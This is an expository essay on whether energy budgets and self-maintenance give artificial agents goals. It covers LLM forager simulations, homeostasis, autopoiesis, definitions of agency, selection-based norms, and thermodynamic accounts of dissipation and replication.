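# Energy Budgets, Self-Maintenance and the Origin of Goals in Artificial Agents

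## What does it mean for an artificial agent to have a metabolism?

Metabolism is the set of processes by which a living thing takes in matter and energy and uses them to act and to repair its body. An organism that stops doing this dies, and some biologists and philosophers have long traced the goals of organisms to that fact. Since about 1950, engineers and programmers have built artificial systems with a comparable feature, called an energy budget. This is a limited store that activity drains and that the system must refill to keep running. The store may be measured in joules, a number in a simulation, money, or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).

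Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in control of simulated foragers on a 30-by-30 grid. A forager uses 1 unit of energy to stay still for one step and 2 to move one square, and it gains energy from food. The program removes a forager when its energy reaches zero. In the harshest trials, each agent started with 20 units, enough to stand still for twenty steps or walk for ten. The prompt describes the grid and the possible actions but doesn't mention eating or staying alive. The models collect food anyway, which raises the question of whether the forager wants food or only behaves as if it did.

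It is better to start with the model's behaviour than to ask it whether it needs food. The model writes out its reasoning at every step, but a model trained on human writing will readily say that it needs food, whether or not it does.

### Goal-directed behaviour

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, recognises a goal-directed system by its persistence and plasticity. A persistent system keeps pursuing the same end despite disturbances, and a plastic one changes course when a disturbance requires it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle shows both. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have too.

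We can therefore test the forager by starting it in a different corner, moving the food, or putting an obstacle in the way, and seeing whether it still reaches the food. A single successful trip proves very little. Samengo (2017) points out in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that a car that once travelled from one place to another need not be a self-driving car. To count as one, it would have to reach its destination from different starting points and in different traffic.

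Even very simple systems pass a test based on self-correcting behaviour. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the example of a pendulum, which is driven back towards the centre when pushed to either side. A thermostat does the same for temperature. Ashby's strongest example is an anti-aircraft gun that corrects each shot using radar echoes from the target and from its own bursting shells, and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a gun with a human crew.

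Samengo concludes that whether we see a goal in a system depends a good deal on how we observe and describe it. We say a plant grows because we count as "the plant" whatever shoots up in spring and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn. We say a dog wants to bury its bone because tracking everything in the dog's brain would take far more effort and predict little better. On this view, "the forager wants food" is a good summary of what the forager does, and there may be no further fact to look for.

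*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that a definition of agency is too broad if it applies wherever an observer can name a preferred state. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so such a definition would not distinguish the cell from the thermostat. The paper argues that the two differ in where the standard for the preferred state comes from.

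### Homeostasis and essential variables

In organisms the obvious candidate for such a standard is survival, and Ashby made that idea precise. He started from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the coordinated processes that hold most of an organism's internal states steady. For example, the tissues starve if blood sugar falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. When the level drops towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite rises. When it climbs too high, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood, muscles and skin absorb some, and the kidneys excrete the excess.

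Appetite is also a homeostatic mechanism, so homeostasis extends beyond the body. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river. Ashby treats the two as ends of one continuous series, which makes foraging a form of regulation that works through the environment.

Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does him no harm, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables, and proposed a way to find them without knowing any physiology: displace each variable and observe whether the displacement fades or grows until the system has become very different. Survival can then be defined exactly. A system survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it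 keeps these variables within them.

The forager has one essential variable, its energy $E$, which changes at each step by

$$E_{t+1} = E_t - c_t + f_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for staying and 2 for moving, and $f_t$ is the energy gained from food. The region in which it must stay is simply $E > 0$. This is a crude description of the forager's prospects, though. With 4 units left and the nearest food five moves away, it is still inside the region and, unless food appears closer by, it is going to starve. Later models therefore compute a viable region, the combinations of internal state and surroundings from which a system will persist if the surroundings do not change.

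### Intrinsic and derived norms

Ashby's definitions can be used to determine whether a system stays within limits, but not who or what set those limits. Their source matters because a limit can serve as a norm, a standard of success and failure. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) note that a bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, while it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

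A bath at 40°C is too hot if the thermostat is set to 37°C, but right if it is set to 40°C. This standard is a derived norm because it comes from a designer, user or observer, and the device runs equally well at either setting. A thermostat does have a physical limit of its own. Ashby mentions the melting point of its solder as one thing that might bound the temperature if someone wired it backwards, but the thermostat's regulation has nothing to do with protecting the solder.

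An intrinsic norm is one that a system's own organisation sets. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell whose reactions speed up with heat until, above 57°C, waste builds up faster than it can leave and the cell bursts. The cell's chemistry sets this limit, rather than anyone's choice, and different reactions would set a different one. By avoiding the heat, the cell keeps that same chemistry going. The main arguments for taking such norms seriously as the origin of goals come from Hans Jonas and the theorists of autopoiesis, the idea that a living system produces the components and boundary that make it up.

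On a rival account, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, norms come from natural selection, and an organ is defective when it no longer works in the way that selection favoured. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the order, holding that selection favoured the trait because it already benefited the organism. The dispute matters for machines because a machine could have a history of selection without having a metabolism.

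The forager's norm seems derived, because Masumori and Ikegami wrote the rule that removes the forager when its energy reaches zero. Without that rule, the language model would keep running with a negative energy level and be no worse off.

### Four things called metabolism

The forager's counter is only one of the things people call a metabolism. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of the word. In the weakest, a thing metabolises if its existence depends on energy, which is true of any running program. In the second, an individual has its own finite store of energy, uses it for behaviour, and dies when it can get no more. In the third, which is the biologist's sense, the individual also uses energy to build and maintain its body. Artificial systems approach the second and third senses in four ways.

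| Kind | What activity spends | What replaces it | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy counter in a program | A stored number | Simulated food | The program removes the agent or restricts its actions |
| Simulated chemistry | Simulated food; the molecules that process it also decay | New food from the simulated surroundings; reactions turn it into new molecules | Production cannot restart, because it needs the missing molecules |
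| Robot's power supply | Charge in a battery | A charger or another real source | The robot stops, with its body intact |
| Budget of tokens or money | Tokens or currency | An allowance or earnings | The operator's rules stop the run |

When an agent's energy is only a counter in a program, nothing physical runs down. Boden calls the packets of energy in such programs mere simulations, since the real electricity comes from the wall. The counter can still affect the agent, because the programmer can connect it to anything. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a world in which low energy makes an agent's actions weaker or less predictable. The energy budget then becomes a binding constraint (a limit that changes what the agent can do) well before the energy runs out.

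In a simulated chemistry, an agent can die when a substance runs out, even though the program has no rule for death. Barandiaran and Egbert use only two kinds of substance: food, $F$, and autocatalysts, $A$, which are molecules that help make more of themselves. Two units of $A$ and one of $F$ yield three of $A$, while $A$ steadily decays. Once $A$ is gone, no amount of food can restore it, because making $A$ requires $A$. However, Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reactions and their rates, and the molecules exist only as concentrations in a calculation. Boden makes this last point about *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose animals run on 255 simulated chemicals. She argues that the animals have no actual metabolism because they contain no actual glucose.

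Robots use real energy. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved about the floor on battery power and periodically stopped what they were doing to recharge. Boden grants that robots of this kind metabolise in the second sense. They do not metabolise in the third, because the charge drives their motors but does not repair them. A tortoise with a flat battery stays where it stopped until somebody charges it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) draws the contrast with an organism, whose physical structure begins to decay as soon as metabolism ceases.

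Token budgets are the newest kind of energy budget. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares them to a cell's supply of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, because execution stalls when the budget runs out, however good the agent's control logic is. If an agent starts with $R$ tokens, every step uses at least $c$ tokens, and nothing refills the budget, the agent can take at most $\lfloor R/c \rfloor$ steps.

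Money is a more awkward case because it buys real computation. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran language-model agents on the open internet, charged every model call to a budget that started at 600 dollars, and counted running out as death. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of 15 dollars a day, which is hard to reconcile with death in the biological sense. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has language models run an online business, sets a different fatal point. A run ends only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, and one run continued through fifteen scattered overdrafts.

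### Three claims about energy and goals

People who connect energy budgets with goals may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The shaping claim is that limited energy changes which behaviour appears. Experiments can test this by running the same agent in the same world with the energy drain on and then off, and comparing its behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a design in which food raises the agent's energy but earns it no direct reward, so that training does not simply reward eating. The agent learns from "intrinsic" rewards, such as a bonus for discovering something new. (The designer still writes the formula for these, so they are not intrinsic norms.) Because an agent might chase prey for the novelty alone, the proposed measurements include its average energy, the energy level at which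 it sets off after prey, and how long it takes to recover from its lowest point. Language models have absorbed a great deal of writing about hunger and death, so an experimenter testing one also has to change the wording while keeping the energy drain the same.

The grounding claim is that dependence on energy makes some goals the system's own. More data on foraging cannot establish this by itself because, as Ashby's gun illustrates, two systems can behave identically while their goals come from different sources. The claim needs a philosophical argument that a standard set by a system's organisation belongs to the system in a way that a dial setting does not. It also needs facts about the particular machine, above all what sets the limit and whether the machine's activity maintains the parts that carry it out. If Samengo is right that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the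 agents' borders, the philosophical argument is in difficulty even for bacteria. Defenders of the claim have to show that some borders exist independently of observers. They do not have to show that the system has experiences. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine* ties metabolism to a conscious subject, but it relies on idealism, the doctrine that reality is fundamentally mental, and the grounding claim does not require idealism.

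The strongest claim is that without such dependence there is no real agency. Defending this necessity claim would require an argument that rules out every other source of goals, including the selection history that Millikan relies on. One clear counterexample would refute it, but only if both sides could first agree on what an agent is, and often they cannot. On Barandiaran and Egbert's definition, an agent regulates its interactions with the environment by norms that its own conditions of viability establish. This makes the necessity claim close to true by definition, and it excludes a language model with no budget, whatever the model can do. Boden, by contrast, denies that existing robots are alive or even have bodies, because they lack metabolism in the third sense, yet calls them "in a significant sense autonomous". A defender of the necessity claim has to explain why that sort of autonomy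 falls short of agency.

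## Why would the need to stay in existence give a system goals?

Masumori and Ikegami's forager dies by a rule in the program, but a starving bacterium needs no such rule. Its proteins and its membrane break down, and without energy it cannot replace them. Many philosophers and biologists think that goals begin here. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
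2. Some of what it does, and some of what happens to it, helps the rebuilding to continue, and some gets in the way.
3. Some things are therefore better or worse for the organism itself, whatever anybody else wants from it.
4. An organism that detects this difference and adjusts its behaviour to it has a goal of its own.

Hardly anyone disputes the biology in the first two steps. The difficulty is getting from "sugar helps the bacterium continue" to "sugar is good for the bacterium". David Hume noted that statements about how a thing is never seem to entail a statement about how it ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Immanuel Kant, that a norm can come from whatever makes a thing possible. For example, they argue that if everybody lied all the time, nobody could communicate in language, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. In the same way, a bacterium has to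 take in food to exist.

That answer is still conditional. A car needs petrol if it is to keep moving, but we don't conclude that the car has a stake in getting it. Defenders of the argument have to show why an organism is different.

### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that metabolism distinguishes organisms from machines. A car burns petrol but keeps the same metal, whereas an organism continually replaces the matter it is made of. In a passage quoted in *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), Jonas writes that a living thing keeps its identity by not keeping the same matter, and that it would be dead if it ever became identical with the sum of its matter. Its form lasts, but only because the organism keeps imposing that form on new matter. Jonas called the existence of organisms "their own achievement".

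Later writers call this condition precariousness, meaning that the system's parts and processes would decay if its own activity stopped renewing them. A rock is not precarious, because chemical bonds hold it together and breaking it up takes outside energy. An organism has to work to keep existing, and it can fail. Jonas concluded in 1968 that "to be" is the organism's intrinsic goal.

This gives him a reply about the car. A car with an empty tank is still a car, so it can exist without running. An organism has no such idle state, because its activity and its existence are the same thing. A bacterium therefore satisfies the condition "if there is to be a bacterium" by its own efforts at every moment it exists.

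Jonas also relied on a second argument, which is much easier to doubt. He thought that we know what purpose is because we are alive and want to go on living, and that we recognise the same struggle in a bacterium swimming away from a harmful chemical. This recognition is weak evidence about bacteria, because someone watching the forager walk towards its food may feel it too.

### Autopoiesis and purpose

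Jonas lacked a detailed account of how a thing could make itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, working in Santiago in the early 1970s, supplied one with the concept of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together so that the reactions can go on, and if either the reactions or the membrane fails, so does the other.

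Maturana and Varela (1980) did not think this gave cells purposes. They saw purposes as part of how people describe and explain living systems, and in *Dispensability of Teleonomy* they called purposes unnecessary for understanding how such systems are organised.

Varela later changed his mind. He and Andreas Weber argued that producing itself gives a system a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity, and that a second purpose follows from the first, to make sense of its surroundings in terms of what they mean for its survival. In their example, the laws of chemistry determine how sucrose diffuses and crosses a membrane, but sucrose is food only because bacteria swim towards it and use it to stay alive. They therefore distinguish an organism's environment, meaning the physical influences that reach it, from its world, meaning those influences as they bear on its continued existence.

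The definition of autopoiesis stayed the same when Varela changed his mind, so someone can accept all the biology of self-production and still deny that cells have purposes. Weber and Varela added Jonas's claim that a self-producing thing has a point of view from which its own continuation matters. Some later defenders rely on organisation instead. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, for example, defends an account of purpose based on self-maintaining organisation. This account accepts more than one kind of cause, so that mechanism and purpose can belong to a single causal network. Kant had described an organism as both cause and effect of itself, but he thought purpose might only be how human minds must judge such a thing.

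### From survival to degrees of success

Even if self-production does create a standard, it is a very coarse one, because a cell either is autopoietic or isn't. A bacterium surrounded by sugar and one an hour from starvation are both producing themselves, so by this standard they are doing equally well until the second one disintegrates. Barandiaran (2025) points out in *Organizational accounts of malfunction* that nothing short of immediate death then counts as going wrong. The forager's limit of zero energy has the same defect.

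Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added the degrees that autopoiesis lacks. A system has what he calls adaptivity if it can detect whether its state is moving towards or away from the limits of survival, and can reverse a dangerous tendency before it reaches the limit. For example, a cell in very dilute water swells as water flows in. Without regulation, it keeps swelling until it bursts, though it is fully autopoietic until then. An adaptive cell responds by pumping ions out, so that less water flows in.

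Di Paolo divides an action of this kind into phases. The system senses a negative tendency, activates a mechanism against it, reverses the tendency, and switches the mechanism off. With these phases, the pumping can go better or worse while the cell is still alive. It can start late, run too slowly, or continue after the danger has passed. Barandiaran and Egbert later defined a way to calculate this graded success for a simulated cell.

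Adaptivity does not follow from autopoiesis. A cell living in perfectly steady conditions could go on producing itself without monitoring anything. A thermostat regulates temperature but does not produce itself. The argument therefore needs both self-production, which makes some states bad for the system, and a mechanism that responds to how close the system is to those states.

### Three conditions for agency

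In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde then proposed a general definition, under which a system is an agent if it meets three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system itself, rather than an observer, sets the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every boundary were like that, we would have to ask who draws the boundary around each observer, without end. This argument is also a reply to Samengo's suggestion that observers create agents by deciding where to draw the boundary.

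Their criterion is mutual dependence. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, so that it would run down if isolated. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but does not depend on the plant, so it is not part of the plant. The criterion is awkward for cases like a beaver's dam, which decays without the beaver's repairs and helps keep the beaver safe, so the dam seems to count as part of the beaver. Still, anyone can trace the dependencies, and they don't change with the observer's interests.

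Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interaction with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo it. Barandiaran and colleagues reject defining the agent as whatever gathers and channels the energy for what happens, because of gliding birds. The wind supplies most of the energy for a glide and the bird steers with tiny movements, yet only the bird is flying to a target. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a more extreme example. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and may set millions of people moving to another country, whereas pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules.

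Statistical measures of influence also have trouble identifying actions. When one person dives off a cliff and another falls, only the dive is an action. But after the first split second, the two descents hardly differ physically, because gravity and air resistance govern both.

*Defining Agency* therefore explains asymmetry through modulation, the ability to change the conditions under which system and surroundings affect each other. Let $x$ be the state of the system and $y$ the state of its surroundings. Then

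$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F_Q(x,y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=G_Q(x,y),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(x),\quad p\in Q$$

Here $Q$ stands for all the conditions that shape the interaction, and $p$ for those that the system can alter. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other, but in the third, the change in $p$ over some period $T$ depends only on the state of the system. For the bird, $p$ might be the angle of its wings. For the diver, it is the contact between feet and rock, which one movement of the legs ends. The diver then falls under gravity.

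If this is right, energy matters to agency because the foraging bird will die without it, which gives the bird something to succeed or fail at. Spending energy would not in itself make a movement an action. The bird uses twice as much energy walking as standing still, but that does not make walking twice as much of an action.

The remaining condition, normativity, requires that the system modulate its interaction according to a norm that comes from the system itself. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but we don't count them as actions because they serve no norm of the body's. When a cat warms her kitten, the result satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's organisation, but the kitten isn't the agent because the mother does the warming.

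A bacterium swimming towards food meets every criterion. It produces its own membrane and internal machinery. It changes its interaction with the water by altering the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it. The sugar it reaches feeds the same metabolism that built the flagella. *Defining Agency* specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. This matters because the paper counts any subsystem that enforces a fixed standard regardless of the condition of the whole as an external constraint on the agent, even if it is inside the agent's body.

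The forager does much worse. It has a border only because the program stores a position and an energy level and labels them as one agent. The language model that chooses the moves neither produces the energy counter nor depends on it. The forager's norm is also derived. The forager seems to meet only the asymmetry condition, since it moves when the model chooses a move and the food never pushes it. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other conditions, since without it the moves don't belong to any definite agent.

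Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, which leaves open whether some machine could qualify. The processes in the network need not be chemical reactions, and they mention neural patterns and social habits as other possibilities. A habit is also precarious if it fades unless a person keeps exercising it.

### Norms from natural selection

Ruth Millikan's selection account is a rival to this whole argument. On her view, a heart is for pumping because hearts that pumped helped earlier animals survive and reproduce.

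An account based on past selection handles failure easily. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because its present condition doesn't change what its ancestors' hearts were selected for. The account also handles reproduction, which is a serious difficulty for accounts that derive goals from self-maintenance. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so swimming upriver does nothing to keep them in existence. But if salmon have any goals, reaching the spawning ground is surely one of them.

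Barandiaran collects several objections to the selection account in his paper on malfunction. A new trait may benefit an organism from the first day, but it has no history of selection and so, on this account, no function yet. We would also be unable to judge anything about an organism whose ancestry we don't know. And history seems to be in the wrong place to do the explaining, because an organism's past selection is not among the causes now operating inside it. (A defender can reply that selection explains why those causes are there.)

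Suppose that chemists assembled a cell from simple molecules, and that it fed, repaired its membrane and swam away from poison. The cell would have no norms if norms come from natural selection, but it would have the same basic norms as any bacterium if they come from self-maintenance. Most people would probably say that poison is bad for this cell, which supports the self-maintenance view. Salmon that die after spawning support the selection view just as strongly, because their behaviour serves reproduction at the expense of survival. The two accounts may well describe different sources of norms, in which case the need to survive can give a system some goals while others come from elsewhere.

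### Can a cell make a mistake?

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), think it is a mistake to attribute norms to single cells. A cell has dispositions, just as sugar tends to dissolve in water, but a disposition is not a norm. They imagine Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights a cigarette whenever he sees one, until his doctor warns him and he stops. He still has the urge, but a norm now keeps him from acting on it. They think nothing comparable can happen to a bacterium, because nobody is there to correct it.

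This argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. A pupil has learned to add 2 and does it correctly with every number below 1,000. Asked for 1,000 plus 2, he answers 1,004, and explains that he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". All his earlier answers fit that rule too. If his own version of the rule were the only standard, whatever he did would be right, and "right" would have no meaning. Heras-Escribano and colleagues infer that a norm requires a community that can sanction mistakes, and an individual able to tell "this is correct" from "this seems correct to me". In their view, a cell's failure to survive doesn't make its behaviour incorrect.

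Part of this objection has a good answer, because an organism can malfunction without coming close to death. In one of Barandiaran's medical examples, one kidney is damaged and the other grows and filters more, so for a while the patient's blood stays as clean as before. But the extra load gradually scars the healthy kidney, which gives us a reason to call the first one defective without appealing to anyone's opinion or to evolutionary history.

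Heras-Escribano and colleagues add that we could never separate a cell's own failure from the effects of a hostile environment. Barandiaran again offers a method, which is to check, for each part of the cell, whether changing its activity within its physical limits would have met the need. If a starving cell's intake channels were already working at their maximum and there was food within swimming distance, the cell's swimming was at fault. If no possible change would have saved the cell, we can blame the environment.

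The charge of circularity is weaker. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that the 2009 definition explains individuality by action, action by norms, and norms by individuality. But the detailed version of the definition starts with processes that depend on each other, and it describes this dependence without mentioning action or norms. The definition is not circular for describing an organism whose parts sustain each other.

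No reply can show that a cell recognises its own mistakes, so if following a norm means following a rule in Wittgenstein's sense, cells don't follow norms. Barandiaran prefers a weaker notion from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a natural norm is a level of performance adequate to some function, whether or not anyone has an attitude towards it. The two sides then disagree less than they seem to, because Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour is rich enough to count as goal-directed. A system can have a goal without knowing that it has one. Where the goal comes from is still in dispute, because Heras-Escribano and colleagues would look to evolution for much of the explanation.

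### Does survival matter to the cell?

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett accepts that self-maintenance sets a standard and asks how much that standard can explain. (Enactive theorists, such as Varela and Di Paolo, hold that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its world.) If the standard is mere persistence, only states that threaten survival count as bad, and all the ways of being safely alive have equal value. Barrett doubts that enjoyment, creativity or growth could come from such a standard. Adaptivity doesn't help, because an adaptive system aims only to get back within its limits. The process may improve the system, but only by luck.

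Barrett also questions whether precariousness gives a system any positive reason to value itself. A system can be fragile and keep repairing itself without the repair mattering to it.

Jonas saw part of the difficulty. He wrote that if lasting a long time were the point, life should never have started, since rocks last far longer. He asked "duration of what?", and Weber and Varela take the answer to be the organism's own identity. That explains why a bacterium wouldn't succeed by turning into a rock, but not why one safe and healthy life would be better than another.

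A more promising reply is that an organism contains several self-sustaining networks, each with its own conditions for continuing. A pianist's skill, for example, fades without practice even when the body's needs for food and warmth are met. Barrett grants that this makes the account considerably richer. But each network only has to avoid its own collapse, which gives the pianist a reason to keep playing but not to play better.

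The remaining option is to accept the limit, as Barandiaran does for the norms of single traits. We can eat more than we need, but only the minimum is a requirement. On this reading, the argument from self-maintenance shows that a system has needs, but not whether it cares about them. That is enough for the grounding claim, which concerns whose goals they are and not how they feel. This reading also keeps the list of goals short. A need for energy can explain why an animal or a machine looks for more when its store runs low, but it explains almost nothing the system does when its store is full.

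## What does thermodynamics explain about agency, and where does it stop?

A premise of the argument from self-maintenance is that an organism falls apart unless it keeps doing work. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, explains why. Its laws hold for bacteria, flames and computers, so some physicists and biologists have hoped to use them to define an agent without relying on intuitions about life.

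### Why order needs a continuing supply

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles fit a given large-scale description. A bacterium's atoms can form a puddle of organic molecules in far more ways than they can form a bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, cite an estimate that only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living *E. coli*. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. If we sealed a bacterium off from everything else, the random motion of its molecules would carry it into a nonliving arrangement, and it would end at equilibrium, where nothing changes on a large scale.

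To stay away from equilibrium, the bacterium needs free energy, which is energy that can do work. At a fixed temperature $T$,

$$F = U - TS$$

where $U$ is the total energy and $S$ the entropy. The air in a room contains plenty of energy, but nobody can run a motor on it if the whole room is at one temperature. Strictly speaking, an organism never uses up energy, because the total amount stays the same. It uses up free energy, and the energy itself leaves as heat and waste.

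In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that an adult can't be eating simply to gain matter or energy, because its weight and energy content stay roughly constant. He proposed that organisms feed on "negative entropy", and added in a later note that physicists would have preferred him to talk about free energy. Samengo describes this exchange in animal cells, where glucose arrives with its atoms neatly arranged in large molecules and leaves as carbon dioxide and water, whose smaller molecules can be arranged in many more ways.

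The chemist Ilya Prigogine wrote the balance for any open system as

$$dS = d_iS + d_eS, \qquad d_iS \ge 0$$

Here $d_iS$ is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, and $d_eS$ is the entropy that crosses its boundary. For the system to stay as it is, $dS$ must be zero, so it has to export entropy as fast as it produces it. A single large intake is therefore not enough, because the supply has to continue as long as the internal processes run.

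### Flames, convection cells and metal beads

Prigogine called a pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it a dissipative structure. The standard example is a Bénard cell. If we heat a thin layer of liquid from below, heat at first passes through it without visible motion. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid starts to circulate in regular cells, rising in some places and sinking in others. The cells disappear when the heating stops.

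If the plate cools, nothing in the circulating liquid detects or counteracts the change. A candle flame comes a little closer to self-maintenance, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, but it doesn't look for more wax when the candle runs low. Both systems dissipate free energy continuously, but neither gives us a reason to speak of goals.

Samengo would disagree, having argued that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls, because many starting states then lead to a few final ones. By that standard, a pond that freezes has the goal of becoming ice. Talking this way may be harmless, but it cannot support the grounding claim, which depends on a difference between a pond and a bacterium.

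Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues studied a harder case. They put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one experiment. After about 40 seconds the beads joined into a branching tree that reached the wall of the dish, and the rate of entropy production rose sharply. These trees repair themselves after damage, move towards sources of charge, change shape to get round obstacles, and sweep back and forth collecting charge from the surface of the oil. This behaviour is goal-directed if persistence and plasticity are all that goal-directedness requires.

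One explanation of the tree's survival relies on a disputed principle that systems held away from equilibrium move towards states that produce entropy faster. If the principle holds, the tree survives as a side effect, because an intact tree in this dish carries more current than scattered beads. In a dish where a broken tree dissipated more energy, the same tendency would break the tree. The tree's survival therefore depends on the voltage, container and oil, which the experimenters chose and the tree does not influence, although it does affect how charge is distributed on the oil.

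### Work that rebuilds its own constraints

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed in *Investigations* (2000) that an agent must itself help direct energy into work. Gunpowder burned in the open only heats the air, but inside a cannon it pushes out a ball because the barrel restricts where the hot gas can go. Work therefore needs constraints, and making a constraint usually takes work, such as casting the cannon.

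A cell uses work to build membranes and enzymes, which then channel the release of energy into more work, including the work of building more of them. Kauffman defined an autonomous agent as a system that reproduces itself and completes at least one work cycle, a sequence that returns the machinery to its starting condition so that it can run again. His hypothetical example is a short strand of DNA that copies itself by joining two shorter pieces. Splitting pyrophosphate, an energy-rich molecule, drives the copying, and light drives another reaction that restores the pyrophosphate.

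Kauffman's proposal separates agents from many things that merely burn fuel. A petrol engine completes thousands of work cycles a minute, but none of those cycles repairs the engine. Grey Walter's robot tortoises don't qualify as agents for the same reason. The proposal thus gives a physical interpretation of Boden's strongest sense of metabolism.

Reproduction is a doubtful requirement for agency, because a sterile mule looks for food as purposefully as a horse does. A system could also rebuild its constraints without detecting or correcting anything, which is the gap Di Paolo found in autopoiesis.

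### How much heat must a replicator release?

The physicist Jeremy England worked out what thermodynamics requires of reproduction. The laws that govern individual particles work equally well in reverse, so a film of two molecules colliding looks normal when it runs backwards. A film of one bacterium becoming two does not. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used the connection between this one-way character and entropy. Let state I be one bacterium with its food, and state II two bacteria. Then

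$$\Delta S_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{\pi(\text{I}\to\text{II})}{\pi(\text{II}\to\text{I})}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability of making that transition in a fixed time, and $\Delta S_{\text{tot}}$ is the total entropy produced in the system and its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant $k_B$. The less likely a process is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce. For a replicator that copies itself at rate $g$ and turns back into its ingredients at rate $\delta$, the limit becomes

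$$\Delta S_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, more than the same reaction can supply.

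England estimated the chance that a new *E. coli* cell would revert to food from the chance that all 1.6 billion of its peptide bonds would break within one 20-minute division. MIT News reported in 2013 that, by this estimate, the bacterium gives off at most about six times the minimum heat. A preprint with the same title (England, 2012) had put the figure at less than three times, so the estimate is evidently rough.

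The bound sets the minimum energy a replicator must dissipate to copy itself at a given speed. It doesn't show that matter seeks to dissipate energy, or that organisms are an especially good way of doing so. England found that a replicator releasing more heat could grow faster, other things being equal, but it could also grow faster by being less durable, with no increase in heat. Neither result implies that replicators will appear, or that those that do will tend toward releasing more heat rather than growing faster.

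Even the bound on growth is open to question. The decay rate $\delta$ refers to a replicator turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from, which is not how organisms die. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that a replicator cannot both copy itself and revert in this way at fixed rates per individual. Suppose a molecule $X$ copies itself from an ingredient $A$ and also decays back into $A$ unaided. If $X$ disappeared mainly by unaided decay, thermodynamics would require it to appear mainly by the reverse process, forming unaided from $A$, and so hardly at all by replication.

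Real replicators don't have this problem because they decay into waste. But then copying and decay are separate processes, and no general law connects their rates. Kolchinsky puts the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula. The minimum falls to 7.6 units of entropy, while the bacterium produces roughly 330 billion. Splitting a single molecule of ATP produces about 20. The general inequality for states I and II still holds, but a biologist can learn almost nothing from it about how fast a bacterium may grow or die.

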